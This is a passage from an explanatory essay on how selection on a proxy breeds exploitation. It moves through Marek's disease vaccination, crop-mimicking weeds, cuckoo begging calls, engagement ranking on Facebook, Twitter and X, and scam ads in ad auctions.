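| Fitness in unvaccinated birds | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Fitness in vaccinated birds | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Infected unvaccinated birds killed | 50% | 83% |
| Infected vaccinated birds killed | 17% | 50% |

Vaccinating a flock lets the virulent strain displace the mild one, which would otherwise win. At first, vaccination cuts deaths among infected birds from 50% to 17%. Once the virulent strain has taken over, vaccinated birds die as often as unvaccinated birds used to, and unvaccinated birds do much worse than before.

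Because the constant *b* doesn't appear in *v*\*, a vaccine that also halved every strain's transmission would leave the best virulence unchanged, although a large enough cut would stop the disease from spreading. The square root is only a convenient choice, and virulence moves in the same direction under other curves with diminishing returns.

### The chicken experiments

In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) tested the central prediction on 200 chicks. They divided the chicks into ten groups of 20, with one vaccinated and one unvaccinated group for each of five strains. The vaccinated chicks received HVT, the first commercial vaccine, at one day old, and the researchers infected all the chicks eight days later.

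The mildest strain, HPRS-B14, killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months. The two most lethal, Md5 and 675A, killed all of them within ten days. Only a few vaccinated birds died, all late in the experiment and all from the most virulent strains.

At any given time, a vaccinated bird shed less virus than an unvaccinated bird with the same strain. But unvaccinated birds with the lethal strains died before shedding much. Vaccination kept birds with these strains alive and infectious for weeks, which raised the total virus they shed by several orders of magnitude. They then shed more in total than birds with the mildest strain. For the mildest strain, vaccination reduced the total.

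A second experiment measured transmission directly. The researchers housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated companions. Unvaccinated birds infected with Md5 or 675A died so quickly that none of their companions caught the virus, but when the infected birds had been vaccinated, every companion caught it and died.

A slightly less lethal strain, 595, took six days longer to kill all the unvaccinated birds it infected. That was long enough for it to reach every companion bird even without vaccination, although vaccination still sped up its spread.

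Antibodies from a vaccinated mother can also partially protect her chicks. With strain 675A, chicks without these antibodies infected none of their companions, while chicks with them infected all of their companions, which then died. Read and colleagues also tested 675A in modern commercial chickens whose mothers had been vaccinated, as on real farms. The strain spread to both vaccinated and unvaccinated companions, and the vaccinated ones stayed infectious for about two weeks longer because they survived.

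These experiments compare the same strain in similar birds with and without vaccination, which is the comparison needed to support a claim of amplification. They establish that vaccination can keep extremely lethal strains in circulation but, as Read and colleagues say, not that it produced those strains.

### Objections to the vaccine explanation

A more severe form of the disease, with tumours in younger birds, had appeared by the 1950s, well before the first vaccine. This suggests that something other than vaccination started the rise in virulence.

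Farming is the main rival explanation, because in the formula, slaughtering birds earlier raises *d*, which raises *v*\* even if *r* is zero. Broilers, chickens raised for meat, now live about half as long as they did 60 years ago. If slaughter ends most infections, the shorter lifespan alone would roughly double *v*\*.

In *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution*, Rozins and Day (2016) model a barn that farmers empty, clean and restock every few weeks. A strain with virulence *v* has fitness β(*v*)/(*v* + μ), where β(*v*) is its transmission rate and μ is the loss of virus between flocks, expressed as a daily rate over the life of a flock. If one infection in a hundred carries over to the next flock, μ is about 0.11 a day with a 42-day cycle and half that with an 84-day cycle. Shorter cycles therefore favour more virulent strains.

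In this model, more thorough cleaning also favours virulence, unless it eliminates the virus. Crowding reduces virulence, because a fuller barn lets more virus survive until the next flock arrives, and a virus with a longer future loses more by killing its host. Many people would expect crowding to favour virulence, and Read and colleagues list it among the possible causes. The case that shorter lives increase virulence is stronger than the case that crowding does.

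Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, accept that the theory probably fits Marek's disease but argue that it applies to far fewer diseases than earlier work suggested. The theory assumes that host deaths stop a virus from evolving to spread faster. Many human respiratory infections kill about one patient in a thousand, so even a tenfold increase in deaths would hardly reduce their spread, and something else must limit their evolution. With influenza, the limit may be that sicker patients stay at home and meet fewer people.

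The theory also assumes that a virus overcomes immunity by growing faster. But viruses often escape immunity by changing the molecules the immune system recognizes, as influenza does, and a strain that escapes this way need not be more dangerous to unvaccinated people. Bull and Antia note that decades of human vaccination have produced no large increase in virulence, with whooping cough as a possible minor exception.

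Researchers can't fully explain why Marek's disease is different. Farmers often vaccinate nearly every bird, which makes selection strong, and virus left on the barn floor can infect other birds after its host has died. Few human diseases share these conditions.

Leaky vaccines can also make an infection milder for the next bird infected. In *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, Bailey, Cheng and colleagues (2020) placed groups of three infected birds with 15 unvaccinated birds for two days at a time, exposing 1,080 unvaccinated birds in all. Nearly all of them caught the virus, whether or not the birds that infected them had been vaccinated. But only 53% of those infected by vaccinated birds developed visible disease, compared with 98% of those infected by unvaccinated birds. Vaccinated birds carried less virus, so they passed on a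 smaller dose.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because Bailey and colleagues used a single strain that was much less lethal than the worst ones, and unvaccinated birds lived long enough to spread it. Unvaccinated birds infected with Md5 or 675A did not spread the virus. Vaccination can therefore make a moderate strain less harmful to the birds around the vaccinated ones and also allow the deadliest strains to persist. Bailey and colleagues add that virulence might evolve even higher in partly vaccinated flocks, since the unvaccinated birds would survive longer too.

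### Weeds that look like the crop

In crop mimicry, farmers select for weeds that resemble the crop. A farmer who weeds by hand pulls up whatever doesn't look like the crop, so the weeds that look most like it survive to set seed. Sorting harvested seed by size or weight would likewise favour weeds whose seeds match the crop's.

The Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that rye and oats were once weeds that came to resemble wheat because farmers left the lookalikes alone (Williams 2020, *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*). Biologists now call this Vavilovian mimicry.

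Barnyard grass in Chinese rice paddies provides the best genetic evidence. On dry farmland the plant sprawls and has red or purple stem bases. In paddies it often grows upright with a green base, and its seedlings are hard to tell from rice.

Ye, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, compared the two forms by sequencing 328 samples from the Yangtze River basin. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) describes mimetic, non-mimetic and mixed groups among the samples. The mimics descended from non-mimics about 1,000 years ago. They are less genetically diverse and passed through a bottleneck, a period when only a small population left descendants. Parts of the genome that show signs of selection contain 87 genes thought to affect plant shape. One of them, *LAZY1*, helps control the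 angle at which shoots grow.

Longjiang Fan, who led the work, describes its field trials in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*. In 2017 his group grew more than 800 samples in one experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, and repeated the trial the next year with about 250. Growing the plants side by side matters because a weed might otherwise look like rice simply from growing in water.

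A bottleneck alone would be weak evidence of weeding, since a few plants colonizing the paddies could also have caused one. The selection on genes for plant shape is stronger evidence, although an upright weed might have done better among closely planted rice even without weeding. The date also fits. Around that time, under the Song dynasty, the population was growing quickly and a fast-maturing rice allowed two harvests a year, so farmers may have weeded more intensively.

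If hand weeding maintains the mimicry, the mimic should be less common where farmers don't weed by hand. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* reports that it has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States, where ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed. Kenneth Olsen, a co-author of the genetic study, suspects that this is because American farmers use machines, but the two regions differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

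Weeds can adapt to herbicides as well as to hand weeding. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, which sequenced 737 barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 countries, found several mutations that protect the weeds from herbicides. Resembling rice doesn't help a weed survive spraying, but resistance gives it the same kind of advantage that mimicry gives it when farmers weed by sight. Fan asks whether weeds in sprayed fields are now losing their resemblance to rice, and whether that resemblance makes them less able to survive or reproduce. If it does, they should lose it faster.

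### Begging calls in the wrong nest

Cuckoos and many cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, which raise the chicks. The host parents can't measure hunger directly, so they divide food partly according to how the chicks call and gape.

A chick in an ordinary brood has a reason not to exaggerate its hunger too much, because taking food it doesn't need deprives siblings that share many of its genes. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) point out that a parasitic chick usually has no relatives in the nest, which could change how much it loses by begging and therefore how honestly it begs.

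A common cuckoo chick removes the host's eggs or young and then needs about as much food as a whole brood. To test how it gets that much, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced a host's brood with a single blackbird chick, according to Times Higher Education. The parents brought it one chick's share of food, but when the researchers played recorded cuckoo calls beside it, the parents brought enough for a brood. The cuckoo's rapid call sounds like several chicks at once. In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (1999), Kilner, Noble and Davies later examined the begging signals of reed warbler chicks and how the cuckoo exploits them.

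Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) suggest that parasitic chicks may beg harder because they need more food, which would make their intense begging honest. They propose comparing how begging changes with hunger in parasites and in host chicks. The blackbird experiment avoids this problem because the chick stayed the same and only the sound changed. Even an honest cuckoo would exploit its hosts, since the food goes to a chick that carries none of their genes.

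A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated signal that draws a stronger response than the natural one. If cuckoo begging calls had this effect on every species, a cuckoo could use almost any nest. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested the calls on barn swallows in north-eastern China. Cuckoos there had parasitized 62 of 373 Oriental reed warbler nests in one earlier study and none of 349 swallow nests in another, although they do occasionally parasitize swallows.

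The researchers placed a speaker near swallow nests and filmed the parents for an hour at a time while it played swallow chicks' calls, the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers, or nothing. In 2023 they added the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows. They expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but males made fewer feeding visits during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer visits only during the calls of cuckoos raised by warblers.

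The cuckoo recordings were 3 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which could explain some of the difference in feeding between them. The lower volume can't explain why feeding was lower during the cuckoo recordings than during silence. But the silent hour always came first, so the comparison with silence depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the order. The calls of a swallow-raised cuckoo came from a single bird, recorded on a phone. The nests also still held swallow chicks, whereas a real cuckoo chick would normally have been alone.

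Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence against the idea that one call works on every host. Other calls do work more widely. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which calls of the shiny cowbird, another parasite, increased feeding by one of its hosts, the house wren, and by the great tit, which it doesn't parasitize.

Some parasites also adjust to their hosts within a lifetime. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks usually grow up in fairy-wren nests and hatch with calls similar to those of fairy-wren chicks. When researchers moved them to thornbill nests, their calls changed as they grew until they closely resembled those of thornbill chicks, as *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes. This ability to adjust presumably evolved by selection.

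### How far the comparison with designed systems goes

All three cases involve selection on a proxy, the core of the four-step loop. They also suggest that an exploiting behaviour can be closely fitted to one rule. The deadliest Marek's strains die out in unvaccinated flocks, and a cuckoo call that works on warblers can deter swallows. A trick that dominates one platform's feed may likewise do badly on another.

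Inheritance is an important difference between viruses and page operators. A lethal strain spreads mainly through its own descendants, whereas an operator can copy a stranger's trick the same day or invent a new one. The formula for virulence doesn't account for such copying or invention. It would fit language-model agents that evolve strategies by copying and variation better than it fits people.

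Biological selection is also slow. Years pass between jumps in the virulence of Marek's disease, even though farmers raise about 59 billion chickens a year. Barnyard grass had about a thousand annual generations to evolve its resemblance to rice. Over that many generations, a survival advantage of 1% a year multiplies the ratio of plants with a trait to plants without it by about 21,000, so even careless weeding could have been enough. By contrast, an operator who checks clicks daily can find out within a day whether a new headline works.

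Designers can change the rule without waiting for evolution. Swallows took many generations to evolve defences against cuckoos, such as attacking them and rejecting foreign eggs, while a platform can replace its ranking formula in a day. But a new rule helps only if it corrects what the old one missed. The poultry industry responded to more virulent strains with two further generations of vaccine. Bull and Antia write that newer vaccines apparently block transmission, but Bailey and colleagues describe every generation as leaky, and strain 675A spread between vaccinated birds in the 2015 experiments. Read and colleagues recommend adding measures that block transmission, such as better hygiene, but in Rozins and Day's model, cleaning that doesn't eliminate the virus selects for more virulent strains.

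It also matters who is harmed. Warblers that feed a cuckoo lose their own brood, and a farmer who misses a weed loses rice, so both have a strong reason to get better at spotting the intruder. The platform in the creator game, however, gains engagement while its users lose. Marek's disease is closer to the platform's case, because the vaccine protects the farmer's own flock and the worst of the harm falls on unvaccinated birds.

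## What engagement ranking has amplified on social networks

Engagement ranking can increase harmful content in three ways. It can give existing harmful posts more reach. It can lead more people to produce such posts for clicks or money. It can also change what ordinary producers such as newspapers and political parties post, even if they never set out to exploit the ranking.

Comparing two feeds built from the same day's posts can reveal extra reach, but not extra supply or a change among ordinary producers, because those would affect both feeds.

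### From predicted actions to one score

The weighted sum that a feed uses to score a post for a particular user has this form:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub> + ...

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and *w*<sub>1</sub> is its weight. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

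The Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents showing Facebook's weights. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company introduced a points system in 2018 in which a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. The table applies those points to three posts, using invented numbers of actions per 100 viewers.

| Post | Likes | Reactions | Comments | Total actions | Points |
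|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 60 |
| Local news article | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 47 |
| Insult aimed at some group | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 113 |

The insult gets the fewest responses but the highest score. With the other weights unchanged, it outscores the photo whenever a comment is worth more than 3.5 points. The formula gives a comment the same 30 points whether it thanks the author or calls him a bigot.

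Nobody in this example has changed what they post, so the insult gains only reach. Its author may of course notice.

### The page farms of Kosovo and Macedonia

In 2019, Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, wrote an internal report about operators in Kosovo and Macedonia who ran clickbait pages aimed at Americans. Hao (2021) describes his findings in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, published in MIT Technology Review. According to an earlier headline in the magazine, the operators reached 140 million Americans a month. Hao writes "nearly half a million", probably a slip for nearly half of all Americans.

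Allen found that 75% of the users who saw the farms' content had never followed any of their pages. Facebook's recommendation system had put it in their feeds. This is strong evidence that recommendations extended the farms' reach, since a feed limited to followed accounts would have shown those users the content only if a friend shared it. But the figure counts people rather than views, and each follower may have seen far more of the content. We would also need the same figure for harmless pages to tell whether the ranking favoured clickbait in particular.

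The farms produced more because Facebook paid them. In 2015 it launched Instant Articles, which opened publishers' articles inside its own app, where it could place ads and keep 30% of the revenue, with the rest going to publishers. Large Western publishers soon lost interest because the payouts were too low, but from 2016 the programme accepted publishers in poorer countries, where the same payouts could provide a good living. In Myanmar, a clickbait operator could earn thousands of dollars a month, about ten times the average salary.

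The farms could also get up to twice as many users to click on an article by posting it on several of their pages. According to Allen's report, up to 60% of the web domains in Instant Articles at one point used the farms' writing tactics.

In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar belonged to legitimate media. Instant Articles opened worldwide in 2016, and the number fell to two a year later and to zero by 2018. The timing is consistent with the programme's payments causing the decline, but without a comparable country outside the programme, their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in Myanmar in those years.

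Farms also adapted their subjects to what performed well. Twinmark Media, a clickbait company in the Philippines, moved from celebrity news to promoting Rodrigo Duterte during his 2016 presidential campaign. Former employees told researchers that they had experimented and found that pro-Duterte posts did best, although many people assumed that politicians had hired the company.

Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, disputed Hao's core findings and said many of the pages she identified in Cambodia and Vietnam never earned money on Facebook. He confirmed that about half of the Cambodian pages had registered for a payment programme at some point. David Agranovich, who led the company's work against organized threats, objected that the pages in Allen's report belonged to financially motivated spammers, not overt influence operations.

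Facebook did remove such pages from its payment programmes, often after hundreds of days, and the operators then set up new ones.

### Facebook's 2018 change

The points system was part of a larger change. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told its product managers to aim for more interaction between friends and family, which the company called "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was bad for people. According to internal memos, the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017.

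The change largely worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

Facebook's data scientists found that the harm from emphasizing comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

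The documents are most useful for showing how ordinary producers responded, which outside researchers can rarely observe. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it. At 30 points each, those comments would have counted for as much as 480,000 likes, before the multipliers Facebook applied for how closely people were connected. Peretti said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". Competitors in the creator game face similar pressure, since they lose their slot if they refuse to use tricks.

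Political parties made similar complaints to Facebook's researchers. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but that "you use what works". The researchers also heard such complaints in Taiwan and India.

These are self-reports from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame an algorithm. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, but the clashes could explain that rise even if Facebook's ranking had no effect. The change also didn't favour every combative publisher, since the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic. Still, the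 parties were admitting to something unflattering, and parties in several countries gave much the same account, so it is reasonable to believe that some of them changed their posts in response to the ranking.

Facebook staff looked for ways to weaken the effect. One was to stop boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of users would reshare or comment on. Early tests reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made this change for civic and health information. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the metric that had caused the problem.

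Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company was denying a much broader claim than its researchers had made. Lars Backstrom, Facebook's vice president of engineering, said that people find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

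### An audit of Twitter

The Facebook documents contain little information on how much angrier a ranked feed is than an unranked one. Milli and colleagues measured this on Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

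An earlier version of the paper gives the results for political tweets as percentages:

| Share of political tweets that | Newest first | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Express anger | 52% | 62% |
| Express hostility towards the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Come from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Come from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The ranking raised expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary) across all tweets and by 0.75 among political tweets. Hostility towards opponents rose by 0.24, and readers' feelings about the other side worsened by 0.17 after they read the ranked tweets. Engagement ranking also showed users more posts from the other side, so these effects did not come from limiting them to people who agreed with them.

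To test whether people want the angry tweets that ranking promotes, Milli and colleagues asked users about each tweet and whether they wanted to see others like it. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so ranking improved the proxy while selecting political tweets that users said they wanted less.

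The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This selection was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility reduced it substantially without giving people more content from their own side.

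The experiment's ranking by stated preference chose from only 20 tweets, about half of which had already been picked by engagement ranking. A platform could choose from far more, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a full feed ranked by stated preference would look. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

The audit compares the same users at the same moment, so it is good evidence about reach. But it may underestimate the total effect. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded such tweets, the chronological feed would contain them too.

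### Feedback between ranking and readers

In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model how the effect on reach builds over time. News items in their model lie on a line, some near the truth and some far to either side. Readers with their own opinions arrive one after another. Most prefer to click on items from their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top of the ranking.

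After clicking an item, a reader may "highlight" it (like or share it) if it is close to their own view. Readers with extreme views do this more often. Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, each highlight adds a further η, and the next reader sees the items in order of popularity.

After many readers, the share of clicks going to items at position *y* is roughly proportional to

(1 + η·μ(*y*))·*f*(*y*),

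where *f*(*y*) is how common such items are and μ(*y*) is how many highlights they would attract per click without ranking. The approximation assumes that an item's average rank falls in a straight line as its expected popularity rises, which the researchers' simulations support.

Suppose 80 of 100 articles are moderate and attract 2 highlights per 100 clicks, while the other 20 are extreme and attract 10. With η = 0, the extreme articles get 20% of clicks. With η = 30, the moderate articles have a total weight of 80 × 1.6 = 128 and the extreme ones have 20 × 4 = 80, so the extreme articles get 38% of clicks. As η grows without limit, the share going to the same 20 articles approaches 56%.

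In simulations by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, which gives the platform a reason to choose a high η.

The result reverses if moderate readers share as readily as extreme ones. Most readers in the model hold views near the truth, so accurate items then get the most highlights, and a higher η makes what people read more accurate and less polarized. Germano and colleagues think this describes subjects such as sport and entertainment. For politics, they cite Facebook data in which extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to be shared heavily. Weighting sharing heavily is therefore harmful only where the people who share most differ from other readers in a harmful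 way.

One study used Facebook's 2018 change to test the model's prediction about polarization. It drew on 26,558 responses to Italian polls from June 2017 to June 2018, comparing people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. After the change, the share placing themselves outside the moderate centre rose by about 5 percentage points more in the internet group. The overall share had started at 36%. The difference appeared from the third month. Hostility between party supporters also increased by about 0.12 standard deviations.

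Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio compared Facebook users with users of other social media in American surveys. The share with very liberal or very conservative views was 19% before the change, and it then rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users, depending on the statistical specification. These figures come from the working paper version of their 2026 journal article.

This evidence is only suggestive. The Italian polls didn't ask about Facebook, and Italy was heading into a general election, which may have affected people who follow politics online differently from everyone else. The estimates do hold up without the interviews from January to March 2018. The American surveys were few and irregular, so it is hard to check whether the two groups were already diverging. If the effect is real, it combines all three routes, because Facebook changed the ranking for everyone and producers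 had months to respond.

### Ragebait on X in 2026

In August 2026, news outlets reported that X's algorithm favoured ragebait. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of Japanese posts on X, defines ragebait as content designed to provoke anger to gain engagement. The news reports were about *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which measured something slightly different.

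The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and a browser extension collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from an account the participant already followed more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed.

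They compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| Compared with users' stated values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | not given | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | not given | 0.25 | 0.22 |
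| Values in posts they replied to | not given | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from the accounts users followed had a correlation of 0.30 with the users' values, so people had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values. The ranking then favoured the posts that matched those values less. In a replication, the ranking's correlation with users' values was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

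Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the system to show people more posts they disagree with. People tend to like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply in order to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of the actions recorded, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, if every other action counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who keeps arguing with conservative posts could therefore lead the system to show her more of them.

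The researchers say they haven't tested this explanation causally. Their analysis of individual behaviour also covers only 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the result for replies is based on only about 65 actions.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This goes further than the paper, which found that users were less likely to like or repost such content. The paper also didn't measure outrage directly. The values that X promoted most were conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, which posts can express without anger.

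*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) provides more direct evidence from X. Toxic content was 39% more common in the For You feed than in the chronological one, and polarizing content was 32% more common. The increase in toxic content was 80% for left-leaning users and not significant for right-leaning ones. Epstein and colleagues found a similar partisan difference. However, the audit used software agents, which may not use a feed quite as people do.

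X may now recommend less ragebait. *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had since cut such recommendations by an order of magnitude. The article gives no data to support his claim.

### Whether ranking is the main cause

People choose much of what they see, and those choices may be responsible for some of what is blamed on ranking. Studies that Milli and colleagues discuss found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Before those studies, many people believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step.

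Experiments on real users give mixed results. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Facebook and Instagram switched some users to a chronological feed and found no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. The experiment tested only how different posts affect the people who see them. Everyone else kept the ranked feed, so publishers and parties had no reason to change what they posted.

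*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a longer test around the 2024 election. A browser extension reordered the feeds of desktop users on three platforms for six months, with 9,386 people randomly assigned to one of five alternative rankings or a control group. The alternatives, which included bridging-based ranking, lowered polarization without necessarily reducing engagement. But they didn't affect well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported more negative experiences on social media. Ranking seems to have some influence on political hostility but little on several other things critics blame it for.

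Turning ranking off may also fail to undo its effects. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* describes a seven-week experiment on X in 2023 in which turning the algorithm on moved users' political views to the right, but turning it off had no comparable effect. One possible reason is that people keep following the accounts they found through ranking after it is turned off. If so, the 2020 experiment would tend to underestimate the effects ranking had already had.

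The most direct challenge comes from a simulation in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). It had 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real American survey respondent. In each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. A user's feed held ten posts, five from followed accounts and five popular ones from accounts the user didn't follow.

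Over five runs, the network reproduced familiar problems. About 92% of follows were between users of the same party, and a tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. Strongly partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg then tried deliberately extreme versions of six changes.

| Change | Most followers of any user | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|
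| None | 203 | Slight |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Larger |
| Favour posts with fewer reposts | 132 | No measurable change |
| Boost posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic, reasoned posts | 168 | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Little change |
| Hide users' biographies | 192 | Little change |

Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts raised the share of follows across party lines from about 8% to 13%, but it also concentrated attention slightly more on a few posts and users. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from how networks grow through emotional sharing, and that ranking may matter less than people think.

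They describe these problems as arising without recommendation algorithms, but half of every feed in their basic version consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is a better test of their claim, and its results are mixed. Attention became far more equal without the ranking, so ranking caused much of that inequality. But users still followed their own party, and partisans gained a larger advantage in followers. That advantage was small in the basic version, where the correlation between partisanship and followers averaged 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

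A simulation like this can show that sharing and following are enough to produce party clusters among users who behave as the simulated ones do. Researchers can also change the feed for everyone at once and let the network regrow, which they can't do in an experiment on a few thousand real users. But the simulation can't show that real people behave this way, and a language model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate how partisans act. Larooij and Törnberg themselves warn of such biases.

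Comparing simulations with human experiments helps test whether their results are realistic. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that 13,835 simulated users responded to added news in the same direction as people had in a comparable study. But that simulation ran for only 20 steps and measured engagement with news, so it offers little support for results that depend on thousands of steps of network growth.

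The simulated network also had no page farms and no party press offices. Its users posted about the news, and nobody paid them for reach, so the simulation can't show whether a different ranking would reduce the supply of clickbait or lead a party to post fewer attacks. A feed limited to followed accounts might do little about partisanship but still cut the Macedonian farms off from most of their audience.

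## Scam advertising, pricing bots and trading algorithms

Unlike the page farms, which Facebook paid, a scammer who buys ads is a paying customer. Facebook earns money from his ads and also decides how many people see them.

### How an ad auction works

Meta runs an auction whenever it has a chance to show someone an ad. Instagram, which Meta owns, describes most of the process on a help page:

1. Each advertiser chooses an audience, for example by age, location or interests, and makes a bid.
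2. Meta's models estimate how likely this viewer is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website.
3. The models also rate the ad's quality, partly from how often people hide it and whether its language is sensational.
4. Meta combines the bid, the estimate and the quality rating into a score. The ad with the highest score wins, even if another advertiser bid more.
5. The winner pays. According to Facebook's *Bidding*, a page for developers, advertisers can choose to pay for views, clicks or other actions.

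Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives an ad's score as its bid times the estimated action rate, plus relevance and quality. Google likewise ranks ads by bid, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

Suppose an honest shop and a scammer compete for the same viewers, and each bids what a click is worth to it. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, a common rule in such auctions. All the numbers are invented.

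| | Honest shop | Scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from one buyer or victim | $30 | $2,000 |
| Share of clickers who pay | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Value of a click, and so the bid | $0.60 | $2.00 |
| Predicted clicks per 1,000 views | 20 | 15 |
| Quality adjustment per 1,000 views | +$2 | −$4 |
| Score per 1,000 views | $14 | $26 |

The scam ad gets fewer clicks and a worse quality rating than the shop's ad, and hardly anyone who clicks falls for it. It still wins because each victim loses so much that the scammer can pay $1.20 a click, or $18 per 1,000 views, while the shop would lose money paying more than $12 per 1,000 views. Over a million views, 15 victims lose a total of $30,000, of which the platform receives $18,000.

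A quality score could stop this if the deduction were more than $16 instead of $4. But people who believe a scam have no reason to hide the ad when they see it, so their feedback may come too late to lower its rating.

### Why clicking on one scam brings more

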